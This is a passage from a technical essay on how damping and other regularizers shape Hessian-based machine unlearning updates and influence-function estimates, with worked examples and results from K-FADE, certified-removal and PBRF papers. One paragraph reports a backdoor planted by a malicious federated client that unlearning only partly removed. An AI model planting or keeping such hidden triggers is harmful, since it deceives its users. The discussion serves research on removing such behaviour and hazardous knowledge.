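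This implicit damping can be much larger than the explicit damping λ. The series converges safely only if η is below 1/(s_max + λ), so the implicit term is always greater than s_max/k. For the CIFAR-10 classifier discussed earlier, the largest eigenvalue was about 498. Five thousand iterations would therefore add at least about 0.1, and with λ = 0.01 the total damping would be at least about 0.11.

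Truncating the Neumann series is only approximately equivalent to damping, as *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) points out. In one of the paper's experiments, the task was to adjust 13 artificial data points so that a model trained on them would fit one real point. Many settings of the 13 points gave a perfect fit. The number of Neumann terms determined which of these settings the procedure found, and changing an explicit damping term had much the same effect.

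Preconditioning reduces the implicit damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each step by a damped EK-FAC inverse, so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. Their solver usually finished in fewer than 200 iterations, and the explicit λ was then the main remaining regularizer. In inverse problems, gradient descent on a least-squares problem is called Landweber iteration. Preconditioning it with a damped inverse gives *iterated Tikhonov regularization*, which *Projected iterated Tikhonov regularization in low precision* (2025) studies.

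Conjugate gradient, a faster iterative solver, is harder to describe with a single λ. Its steps depend on g as well as G, so its filter factors depend on the forget set. In exact arithmetic, it also reaches the unregularized solution in no more steps than there are distinct eigenvalues. In the example, two iterations give (1, 10, 0.1), which looks well regularized, and the third gives (1, 10, 1,000). *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* describes the general pattern, called semi-convergence, in which the error falls at first as the solver recovers more of the solution, then rises as amplified noise enters.

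### Lavrentiev and Tikhonov regularization

It is easy to mistake damping for Tikhonov regularization of Gδ = g. Tikhonov's method minimises

‖Gδ − g‖² + λ‖δ‖²

Setting the gradient of the Tikhonov objective to zero gives G(Gδ − g) + λδ = 0, so the Tikhonov update is (G² + λI)⁻¹Gg. The damped update (G + λI)⁻¹g is *Lavrentiev regularization*, which adds λδ to the left side of Gδ = g. *Approximate Deconvolution Reduced Order Modeling* (2015) describes it as Tikhonov's method without the extra multiplication by the transposed matrix, which here is G itself because G is symmetric.

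Bui and colleagues make this mistake in an unlearning paper. They write that the damped update minimises the Tikhonov objective above. It actually minimises

½δᵀGδ − gᵀδ + ½λ‖δ‖²

McKinney and colleagues describe damping as a trade-off between the change in retained outputs and the rise in forget loss, with a penalty on how far the weights move. The formula that Bui and colleagues derive for the length of the damped update is correct despite an error elsewhere.

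Tikhonov regularisation and damping filter the update differently. Tikhonov's factor is s_i²/(s_i² + λ). With λ = 10⁻³, the Tikhonov update in the example is about (1, 0.91, 10⁻⁶), while the damped update is about (1, 9.1, 1). Part of this difference is due to scale, since Tikhonov's factor is one half at s_i = √λ and damping's is one half at s_i = λ. Setting Tikhonov's λ to 10⁻⁶ makes both factors one half at an eigenvalue of 10⁻³. The Tikhonov update is then about (1, 9.9, 0.001), so its second component nearly matches that of the damped update, but its third is still a thousand times smaller.

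In a very flat direction, damping moves the weights by about g_i/λ, while Tikhonov's method moves them by about s_ig_i/λ, which goes to zero with the eigenvalue s_i. This smaller step helps in most inverse problems, because a flat direction contains little except noise. It may be a drawback in unlearning, because flat directions can also contain the most useful part of the forget gradient.

The two names do coincide for an underlying least-squares problem, which is probably where the confusion comes from. Suppose the loss is squared error, so that G = JᵀJ up to a constant, where J now stacks the output derivatives for all the examples. Suppose also that g = Jᵀy for some vector y of desired output changes. Tikhonov regularization of the equation Jδ = y minimises ‖Jδ − y‖² + λ‖δ‖², and its solution is

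(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀy = (G + λI)⁻¹g

Tikhonov regularization of Jδ = y is the same as Lavrentiev regularization of Gδ = g. Tikhonov's method has the factor x²/(x² + λ) when applied to either equation, where x is a singular value of J for the first and of G for the second. The eigenvalues of G are the squares of the singular values of J.

The least-squares interpretation requires a y that produces g, and no such y exists if g has a nonzero null-space component g_N. Damping still returns an update in that case, but the update is not the Tikhonov solution of any least-squares problem with that J.

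Convergence theorems do not automatically carry over between Tikhonov's and Lavrentiev's methods either. *On ill-posedness concepts, stable solvability and saturation* (2017) shows that the limits on their accuracy hold under different conditions. Tikhonov's method also works with any matrix, even a rectangular one, while *Fractional regularization matrices* (2015) restricts Lavrentiev's to symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues.

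That restriction rules out the raw Hessian of many networks. If s_i is negative, damping gives a step in the right direction only when λ is greater than |s_i|. Granziol's estimates for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would require a λ above 82,000. A λ of that size would divide every component with a positive eigenvalue by between 82,000 and about 103,000, which is nearly the same as ignoring curvature. So although Lavrentiev regularization is reasonable for the Gauss-Newton matrix, it is a poor method for a Hessian like this.

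### Limits on the size of the update

Practitioners use "clipping" for several operations that limit the update. The most common is to compute the whole update, then shorten it if it is too long. In the example, shortening the unregularized update to length 10 gives (0.01, 0.1, 10). The shortened update is a hundred times smaller but points in the same direction, so the component most affected by noise still dominates.

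*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) shortens updates this way in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. The method first applies damping with λ = 0.01 and stops conjugate gradient after 10 iterations, so the shortening is its third regularizer. After one of ten clients was removed from a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 71.16% with the shortening step and 65.23% without it.

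The same paper shows that a cautious step can leave a behaviour mostly intact. A malicious client had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made the model give a chosen wrong answer 84.35% of the time. The update reduced that rate to 71.37% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.04 points, while retraining reduced the rate to 9.64%. The experiment can't separate the effect of shortening the step from the effects of damping and early stopping, but all three make the update smaller.

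Imposing the limit while solving gives a different result. Maximise gᵀδ − ½δᵀGδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 10. If the unregularized update is too long, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

(G + λI)δ = g

where λ is the multiplier of the constraint. This is damping, with λ chosen to make the length exactly 10. There is only one such value, because the length of the damped update falls steadily as λ grows. In the example λ comes out near 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the update is about (1, 9.6, 2.5). Optimization researchers call the permitted ball a trust region.

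A norm limit makes λ depend on the scale of g. If we double g and keep the limit at 10, λ rises to about 10⁻² and the update becomes roughly (2, 9.8, 0.2). The third component shrinks by a factor of about 13, even though the forget gradient still points the same way. Summing the forget loss over examples instead of averaging it can therefore affect which directions the update uses. With a fixed λ, doubling g only doubles δ, so its direction does not change.

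Another kind of clipping limits each weight's change separately. Sophia, an optimizer used by the unlearning method SOUL, divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of that weight's curvature and then clips the result to a fixed range. The effect on the update depends on how the eigenvectors line up with the individual weights.

Suppose the unregularized update is (1, 10, 1,000) in eigenvector coordinates, and we clip the change to each weight at 10. If each eigenvector corresponds to a single weight, the result is (1, 10, 10). If instead the second and third eigenvectors each mix two weights equally, at 45 degrees, those weights change by about 714 and 700, and clipping reduces both changes to 10. In eigenvector coordinates, the update is then about (1, 0, 14), so clipping has removed the second component and left the unreliable third one above the limit. No filter factor that depends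 only on s_i could produce both results from the same eigenvalues.

Sophia uses only the diagonal of G, so its update also depends on the coordinates. With the same 45-degree mixing, dividing the gradient by the diagonal gives about (1, 20, 0.2) before clipping. The flat direction no longer dominates, but only because each of the two mixed weights also lies partly along the steeper direction, so its diagonal entry is an average of the two curvatures. If the clipping limit is very low, every entry reaches it and the update keeps only the signs of the gradient.

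A little evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In preliminary experiments on WMDP, McKinney and colleagues found that a copy of SOUL caused significantly more loss of general knowledge than their other baselines at the same level of removal. SOUL differs from those methods in many ways, so clipping may not be the reason.

K-FADE's normalisation fixes the change in outputs instead of the length. With damping, the step is δ = αr/√(gᵀr), where r = (G + λI)⁻¹g. Since gᵀr = rᵀGr + λ‖r‖², every step satisfies

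δᵀGδ + λ‖δ‖² = α²

When damping is small, the output change δᵀGδ usually makes up nearly all of α². McKinney and colleagues found that this normalisation separates the effect of λ from that of the step size. The damping λ then mainly controls the update's direction.

The table therefore compares the worked example's updates after scaling each to the same output change, δᵀGδ = 1. For each update, it gives the first-order rise in forget loss, gᵀδ, and the distance the weights move.

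| Method | Update before scaling | Rise in forget loss | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | (1, 0.1, 0.001) | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.1 | (0.91, 0.91, 0.01) | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| Damping, λ = 10⁻³ | (1, 9.1, 1) | 1.41 | 6.8 |
| Truncation below 10⁻³ | (1, 10, 0) | 1.41 | 7.1 |
| Norm limit of 10 | (1, 9.6, 2.5) | 1.42 | 7.2 |
| No regularizer | (1, 10, 1,000) | 1.73 | 577 |

The unregularized update has the largest rise because it is the exact optimum for this g and G. Damping with λ = 10⁻³ reduces the rise by 18% but moves the weights only 1/85 as far. Linearization error can grow with the square of the distance, so the shorter move more than makes up for the smaller rise. Shortening the unregularized update to length 10 doesn't change its row, since the table already removes differences in length.

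### Very large and very small damping

When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, s_i + λ is close to λ in every direction, so the damped update is close to g/λ. After normalisation this is plain gradient ascent, with no curvature correction. For the same λ, Tikhonov's update is close to Gg/λ. This multiplies the gradient by the curvature instead of dividing by it, so it gives more weight to the directions that disturb the retained outputs most.

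For small λ it helps to write the damped update another way:

δ_i = (1/λ) × [λ/(s_i + λ)] × g_i

The factor in brackets equals 1 − f_i, which is near 1 in flat directions and near 0 in steep ones. Damping suppresses flat directions relative to the unregularized inverse, and steep directions relative to gradient ascent. Normalisation cancels the 1/λ in front, so in K-FADE we can think of λ as the level of curvature below which the update can move freely along a direction.

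Now let λ go to zero. If g has no null-space part, the damped update approaches the pseudo-inverse solution. But suppose that g_N is nonzero, which can happen when G comes from the retain set alone. Multiplying the damped update by λ gives

λ(G + λI)⁻¹g = g_N + the components [λ/(s_i + λ)]g_i with s_i > 0

Every component with a positive eigenvalue goes to zero, and only g_N remains. If we also rescale the update to a fixed length, its limit is g_N/‖g_N‖ times that length. As damping goes to zero, the update therefore becomes a projection onto the null space, which some model-editing methods use directly.

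The pseudo-inverse deletes exactly this part. If the third eigenvalue in the example is zero, the pseudo-inverse still gives (1, 10, 0). Damping gives (1, 9.1, 1) at λ = 10⁻³, about (1, 10, 1,000) at 10⁻⁶ and about (1, 10, 1,000,000) at 10⁻⁹, so its direction approaches (0, 0, 1) as λ shrinks. The limiting directions of the two methods are perpendicular, although both methods are standard ways to handle a singular matrix and a user might expect them to agree for small λ.

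Other regularizers either delete g_N, as truncation does, or keep it, as damping does. Tikhonov's method deletes it because it first multiplies g by G, and Gg_N = 0. Early-stopped gradient descent keeps it. Each step adds ηg_N to the update and the curvature term has no effect on that part, so after k steps the null-space part is kηg_N, the same as for damping with λ = 1/(ηk).

Lavrentiev's method has a convergence theorem, but it doesn't cover this case. Hofmann, Kaltenbacher and Resmerita (2015), in *Lavrentiev's regularization method in Hilbert spaces revisited*, prove that the regularized solution approaches the exact solution nearest to the initial guess. They assume that the noise-free equation has a solution and that λ shrinks more slowly than the noise in the data. If g_N is only sampling noise, the second condition means keeping λ large compared with ‖g_N‖, so that g_N/λ stays small.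 If g_N is a real part of the forget gradient, the equation has no solution, and damping uses g_N in the update while the pseudo-inverse ignores it.

How close a real method comes to the projection limit depends on the spectrum. K-FADE's normalisation implies λ‖δ‖² ≤ α², so no step can be longer than α/√λ, and a step reaches that length only if g lies wholly in the null space. For the biology part of WMDP, McKinney and colleagues used α = 2 × 10⁻³ and λ = 10⁻¹⁴, which allows steps up to 20,000 long. A step that long would almost certainly ruin a seven-billion-parameter model, yet after all its unlearning steps theirs still scored 57.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 58.4%. The actual steps were presumably far shorter. If so, very little of the forget gradient lay in directions where the estimated curvature was below 10⁻¹⁴, and the eigenvalues that K-FAC and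 EK-FAC assigned to the flat directions accounted for most of the limit on the update's size.

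## The view that regularization is a safeguard and the data do the selecting

Most papers that damp the inverse give a numerical reason for it. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes adding λI as a way to make the Hessian positive-definite and well-conditioned, and McKinney and colleagues say damping improves numerical stability. On this view, the forget gradient g and the curvature G determine what the update removes, and λ only prevents division by numbers close to zero.

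A good argument for this view is that λ is a single number and carries no information about virology or computer security, whereas g and G summarise millions of words of text. McKinney and colleagues used the same damping, 10⁻¹⁴, to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology and of computer security, but changed the forget set, the retain set and the step size. Changing λ alone probably could not have turned one removal into the other.

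If damping is only a safeguard, a wide range of λ should stabilise the inverse while leaving the update nearly unchanged. The worked example, with eigenvalues 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶ and g = (1, 0.1, 0.001), has no such range. The update is about (1, 9.1, 1) at λ = 10⁻³ and (1, 10, 91) at λ = 10⁻⁵, and it settles near (1, 10, 1,000) only when λ is too small to stabilise the inverse.

But suppose the last entry of g is 10⁻⁹, so that the example satisfies the Picard condition. The unregularized update is then (1, 10, 0.001), and every λ below 10⁻⁴ gives the same update to within about 1%. So the safeguard view is correct if the forget gradient has very small components in the flat directions.

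### Certified removal in convex models

The view is provably right for some simple models. *Certified removal* is a guarantee that nobody can reliably tell an updated model from one that never trained on the deleted data. Training is random, so *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the guarantee in terms of probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that the updated model falls in the set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that a retrained model does. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

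Their method applies to linear models with the training loss

L(w) = Σℓ(wᵀx_i, y_i) + ½λn‖w‖²

where w holds the weights, ℓ is a convex loss and n is the number of examples. To delete one example, they take the Newton step w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ. Here w* is the trained model, H is the Hessian of the loss on the other n − 1 examples, and Δ is the deleted example's gradient, including its share of the penalty.

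The penalty adds λ(n − 1) to every eigenvalue of H. By convexity, the rest of H has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of H is at least λ(n − 1). The penalty adds no bias to the step, although it resembles damping. The retrained model minimises a loss with the same penalty, so H is the true curvature of the problem.

The error bound follows in a few steps. Suppose no example's gradient is longer than C. At the minimum of the training loss, the penalty's gradient balances the average gradient of the examples, so λw* is no longer than C and Δ is no longer than 2C. The step H⁻¹Δ is then at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)) long. The only remaining error comes from changes in the Hessian along the step. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the second derivative of ℓ changes at a rate of at most γ, the gradient left over after the step satisfies

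‖∇L(w⁻)‖ ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1))

where L now covers only the remaining examples. If the leftover gradient were zero, w⁻ would be exactly the retrained model. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = ¼, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 examples, that is 1 for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.001. For least squares the Hessian is constant, so the leftover gradient is zero and the step lands on the retrained model for any positive λ.

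The direction of even a small leftover gradient can reveal something about the deleted example, so making the gradient small is not enough for certification. Guo and colleagues hide this information by adding a random linear term to the training loss. The larger the bound on the leftover gradient, the more randomness they need.

The experiments in "Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" fit the view that the data do the selecting. The paper trains a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and ranks the training images by the length of the update needed to remove them. Oddly shaped digits needed the longest updates and typical ones the shortest. Since the regularization strength λ was the same for every image, the data must account for the difference. A larger λ still allowed more removals before retraining, though a very large one reduced accuracy.

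*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) obtains a similar guarantee without inverting the curvature. The method takes a few gradient steps from the current weights on the updated data, then adds Gaussian noise. The proof relies on strong convexity, meaning the curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction. If gradients have norm at most C, adding or deleting one of n examples moves the minimum by at most 2C/(mn).

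If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add ½m‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ is the vector of weights. A larger m lets them add less noise but moves the minimum further from that of the original loss, so they choose m to balance the two effects. In both papers, the guarantee comes from a lower bound on the curvature of the training loss itself, and damping a trained network's curvature afterwards does not provide that bound.

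### Why the bound does not carry over to deep networks

Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses, and the survey *SoK* (2026) calls non-convexity a key barrier to certified unlearning. The proof fails at the start because a network's Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, and the penalty in the training loss may be too small to make them positive. Unless the eigenvalues stay above some positive number, the step can be arbitrarily long.

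Removing many examples at once is a problem even for convex models. The bound for removing m examples is 4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)), so removing a hundred gives a bound about ten thousand times larger than removing one does. A behaviour of a language model may depend on far more than a hundred examples.

Guo and colleagues avoid non-convexity by training a linear classifier on features from a fixed network. In a test on photographs of scenes, supporting more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. This approach assumes that nothing needs removing from the network that computes the features, which is where most of a language model's unwanted knowledge would be.

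Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, try to extend the guarantee to whole networks. They add λ to the Hessian after training and require the weights to stay within a distance R of zero during training. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most M and λ exceeds its largest absolute eigenvalue, the distance between the updated and the retrained weights is at most

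2R(MR + λ)/(λ + s_min)

where s_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

If s_min is negative, this bound cannot show that the update helped. Two sets of weights within R of zero are at most 2R apart, so the original model is already within 2R of the retrained one, while the bound for the updated model is always larger than 2R. A larger λ brings the bound closer to 2R by shrinking the update towards zero.

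The same paper reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier as λ increases from 0 to 10,000. The computed bound fell from 35,078 to 44, although these figures may predate a correction to the formula. The measured distance to the retrained weights fell only from 26.5 to 26.2. At λ = 10,000 the update is close to zero, so the original weights were presumably about 26.2 from the retrained ones before the update. The update apparently brought the model no closer to the retrained one at any λ tested, so the small change in distance does not show that λ hardly matters.

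The model's predictions support the same conclusion. Accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 images was 87.97% before the update, 87.83% after it and 82.67% for the retrained network. The certificates were also very loose. Some tests on a small digit classifier used ε = 1,000, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^1000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make ε very small while keeping the model useful.

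*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't require strong convexity, but the guarantee depends on never inverting the Hessian, so it doesn't apply to a damped inverse.

### K-FADE and its benchmark results

With no useful guarantee for language models, the case rests on experiments such as those with K-FADE. The algorithm divides the forget set into K equal parts and takes one step for each:

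1. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC to the retain set at the current weights, which gives G.
2. Compute g, the average gradient on this step's part of the forget set.
3. Compute r = (G + λI)⁻¹g.
4. Add αr/√(gᵀr) to the weights.

The square root in the last step is the normalisation described earlier.

For WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues modified Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They took four steps on biology papers with α = 2 × 10⁻³ and four on computer-security text with α = 5 × 10⁻³, using 2,500 forget sequences per step. The retain set was 4,000 sequences from Wikipedia, plus 4,000 harmless computer-security sequences for the last four steps. They used EK-FAC, refitted it at every step and changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6.

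The result was compared with two other methods, RMU and ELM. RMU disrupts the network's internal activations on the forget set while keeping them close to their original values on the retain set. ELM trains the network to produce harmless, fluent text instead of the unwanted text.

| | Original | K-FADE | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, accuracy | 64.3% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
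| WMDP computer security, accuracy | 44.7% | 27.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 58.4% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| MT-Bench, fluency out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.91 | 6.71 | 6.86 |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

Guessing would score 25% on WMDP, so all three methods removed most of the knowledge it tests. They differ mainly in the last row, which shows the average change in the model's output distribution per token. McKinney and colleagues measured this change on 30,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. K-FADE's figure is a little over half of RMU's, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

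Curvature measured on Wikipedia and computer-security text seems to have protected the outputs on the Alpaca instructions, which are quite different and were not used to fit G. One would expect this if the retain data contributed to the protection. But the comparison with RMU and ELM can't separate the effect of the curvature from that of the damping, because those methods also use different losses and training procedures.

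On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, the goal is to match a retrained model. McKinney and colleagues took a single step on Llama-2-7B with K-FAC and λ = 10⁻⁸. The main score, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The test measures how much more probability each model gives to correct answers about the forgotten authors than to similar wrong ones, and a value near 1 means it finds no difference. The strongest competitor was SimNPO, which trains the model against the forget answers with a loss designed to prevent runaway changes.

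| | Forget quality, 5% of authors removed | Forget quality, 10% removed | Model utility, 5% removed | Model utility, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The gap between 0.87 and 0.63 means little, since neither p-value is evidence of a difference from retraining. With 10% of the authors removed, the test distinguishes SimNPO from the retrained model but does not distinguish K-FADE from it, which is a real advantage for K-FADE. The comparison may favour K-FADE somewhat, because the paper reports the run of each method with the largest product of forget quality and utility, and the researchers tried several step sizes for K-FADE but ran SimNPO with its default settings.

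### Changing the curvature and leaving the regularizer alone

An experiment that changes only the curvature would give better evidence than a comparison of whole methods. McKinney and colleagues ran something close to this on Phi-1.5, a smaller language model, with 10% of the TOFU authors as the forget set. They compared K-FAC, EK-FAC, a diagonal estimate and the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. They also fitted EK-FAC to the retain and forget sets together. For each version, they tried a range of step sizes and compared forget quality with the change in the retained outputs.

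K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well and much better than the diagonal estimate. The diagonal estimate could also reach high forget quality, but only by damaging the model's other abilities. The update therefore seems to need information about the interactions between weights, which the diagonal estimate ignores.

Fitting EK-FAC to both sets generally made the update less specific. This is the paper's best evidence for the safeguard view, because both EK-FAC versions used λ = 10⁻¹⁰ and differed only in the data used to fit G.

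A small example shows why including the forget set in G does harm. Suppose g is 1 in each of two directions, the retain set has curvature 1 and 0.01 along them, and the forget set has curvature 1 along both. With G from the retain set alone, the update is (1, 100). With an equal mix of the two sets, the curvatures are 1 and 0.505 and the update is about (1, 2). When both updates are scaled to change the retained outputs equally, the retain-only update raises the forget loss 3.4 times as much. Including the forget set shrinks the update along the second direction because that direction affects the behaviour the update is meant to remove.

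The comparison between estimators is less well controlled. K-FAC ran with λ = 10⁻⁸ and the others with 10⁻¹⁰. The experiment tried only one value for each estimator, so more damping might have narrowed the diagonal's disadvantage. EK-FAC also approaches the identity matrix as λ becomes very large, apart from the step size. The experiment therefore covers a tiny λ and, in effect, an infinite one, but no values in between.

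Hong and colleagues controlled the regularizer more carefully in their study of influence functions on small digit images. Damping would have blurred the differences between curvature estimates, so they instead discarded eigenvalues below 10⁻⁴ in absolute value from every estimate. They found that more accurate curvature gave better predictions of retraining. In an eight-layer network trained for 1,000 epochs, ignoring the interactions between layers, as K-FADE also does, caused only 8% of the total error in the curvature but 47% of the loss in predictive score.

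The same cutoff can regularize differently depending on the curvature estimate, because it may keep different directions. K-FAC gets many eigenvalues wrong, so a direction may be above 10⁻⁴ in one estimate and below it in another. Part of the benefit of a better curvature estimate may come from truncating the right directions. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff and say that they don't know how sensitive their results are to it. They recommend testing cutoffs from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² and damping from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹.

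### Settings that the data did not choose

McKinney and colleagues call their highest-quality version "less sensitive to damping choice" than the faster ones, which implies that λ affects the faster versions. They publish no sweep over λ, although they point out that changing it takes very little compute after fitting the curvature and computing the gradient. Their values of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸ can't replace a sweep, because the models, tasks and curvature estimates also changed.

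Many papers use much more damping than the arithmetic requires. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 498, a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would have met the paper's own limit for reliable inversion, a condition number of 10⁸. The paper used 0.01, which is 2,000 times as much.

*AIM* (2026), on unlearning in models that handle both images and text, also justifies damping on grounds of numerical stability. It uses a diagonal Fisher matrix from the retain set and sets λ to the average of the diagonal entries. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, as is typical of curvature, this λ exceeds most of them. For the eigenvalues in the worked example, this rule gives λ = 0.34 and an update of about (0.75, 0.29, 0.003). The first component is now the largest, as in plain gradient ascent, although the curvature correction alone would have made it the smallest. Damping of this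 size therefore changes the direction of the update as well as preventing division by zero.

K-FADE's damping is tiny by comparison, but its users restrict the update in other ways. Freezing a weight is equivalent to giving it infinite damping. The feed-forward matrices that K-FADE can change hold 52% of the weights in a model like Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers. To improve specificity, McKinney and colleagues restricted the update to four layers, which froze about 93% of the model. At least some of the specificity in the WMDP results therefore probably comes from a restriction they set by hand. They also chose the loss, which determines g, and the number and size of the steps.

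Even λ = 10⁻¹⁴ may affect what the update removes because, when G is computed from the retain set alone, very small damping can turn the update into a projection onto the null space of G. That null space could be large enough for the forget gradient to have a substantial component g_N in it. The 4,000 Wikipedia sequences contain about two million tokens, so with one sampled gradient per token, the exact curvature of a single feed-forward matrix in Zephyr-7B would have at most two million nonzero eigenvalues out of 58.7 million. K-FAC and EK-FAC assign positive curvature to many of the directions where the exact curvature is zero, so it is unclear how close the actual update came to a projection.

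If nearly all of the forget gradient lay in directions with estimated curvature well above 10⁻¹⁴, λ had almost no effect and the safeguard view is correct for this run. If the update was close to a projection, the data still determined its direction, in the sense that the retain set fixed which directions were flat and the forget set fixed g_N. But the update used g_N only because the regularizer was damping; truncation would have removed g_N with the same data.

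## The view that regularization is part of the question being answered

On another view, damping changes which problem the update solves, so the change is not an error. The damped step (G + λI)⁻¹g may be a bad estimate of G⁻¹g, but it exactly solves a problem that includes a penalty for moving the weights. Each λ defines its own problem, so it makes little sense to ask what the update "really" removes without specifying λ.

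The view grew out of the failure of influence functions to reliably predict the effect of removing a training example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested these predictions by leaving out single examples and training further from the existing weights. Their first network classified iris flowers and was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the predicted and actual changes in a test example's loss had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, it was below 0.15 on both test images they tried.

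The ImageNet experiment also cast doubt on retraining as a benchmark. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes over all the data, removing nothing, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training photographs.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the quantity that the damped estimate does predict. They named it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let θ_s be the trained weights, f(θ, x) the network's outputs and L_F the loss on the data to be removed. For a given ε, the response is the θ that minimises

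(1/N) Σ D_i(f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i)) − εL_F(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ_s‖²

The first term penalises changes in the outputs on the N training examples, the second rewards a higher loss on the removed data, and the third penalises distance from the trained weights. D_i is the Bregman divergence of example i's loss ℓ_i:

D_i(z, z_s) = ℓ_i(z) − ℓ_i(z_s) − ∇ℓ_i(z_s)ᵀ(z − z_s)

This is the gap between the loss at the new outputs z and the tangent at the old outputs z_s. It is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, and zero when the outputs are unchanged. For a language model with cross-entropy loss, it equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions and does not depend on the correct label.

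To get from here to the damped step, write δ = θ − θ_s. The divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, so it has no first-order term. Its matrix of second derivatives there is the average of JᵀH_zJ, which is G. The second derivatives of the network itself would also appear, but only multiplied by the slope of D_i, which is zero. For small δ the objective is therefore, up to a constant,

½δᵀGδ − εgᵀδ + ½λ‖δ‖²

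and setting its gradient to zero gives (G + λI)δ = εg.

In this derivation the Gauss-Newton matrix is the correct matrix, not an approximation to the Hessian. Training need not have converged, because θ_s minimises the objective at ε = 0 by construction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) accordingly describes damping as a numerical fix that turned out to give the exact influence on a different object. The influence is exact only as a rate of change at ε = 0, so for a removal of finite size the step is still a linear approximation.

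*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical answer to the poor performance of the original influence functions. The PBRF is also close to the problem that K-FADE solves, which balances KL divergence on the retain set against the forget loss. The main difference is that Bae and colleagues average the divergence over all the training data, including the example they remove. So although they proposed the PBRF as a substitute for retraining, it describes output suppression at least as well.

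### Five sources of mismatch with retraining

Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts by changing one thing at a time. They tested logistic regression, small regression networks, a network that reconstructs images of digits, several image classifiers and a two-layer transformer language model. In each case they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the resulting networks' outputs on the training data.

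| Source of mismatch | What changes at this step | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained weights, not from scratch | 5.8 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | The penalty ½λ‖θ − θ_s‖² enters | 4.4 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Divergence from the old outputs replaces the training loss | 3.3 | 61.7 |
| Linearization error | A linearised network and a quadratic loss replace the real ones | under 0.001 | 5.0 |
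| Solver error | An iterative solver replaces the exact solution | 0.003 | 3.3 |

The first three together accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network, while all five were close to zero for logistic regression. The correlation between influence estimates and the effect of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across five networks trained on handwritten digits. When the PBRF was the reference instead, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, although the rank correlation was as low as 0.52 for one network. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile but estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

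Only the proximity gap comes directly from the damping term, and its size varied widely between networks. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, it was 0.002, while the other two gaps were each about 0.08, so damping contributed little to the change in the question. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the three gaps were of similar size. These measurements probably understate the effect of damping, because damping mostly affects directions of low curvature, and moving along those directions hardly changes the outputs on the training data, where the researchers measured the distance.

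One of their findings supports the view more directly. Koh and Liang had reported that LiSSA, the truncated-series solver, gave more accurate results than conjugate gradient. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength λ for each solver.

Bae and colleagues' LiSSA runs also had implicit damping. In their small networks, stopping after 5,000 iterations with a step size of at most 0.1 added at least 0.002 to an explicit λ of 0.001, so the total damping was at least about three times the stated value.

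### λ as a prior and as a price

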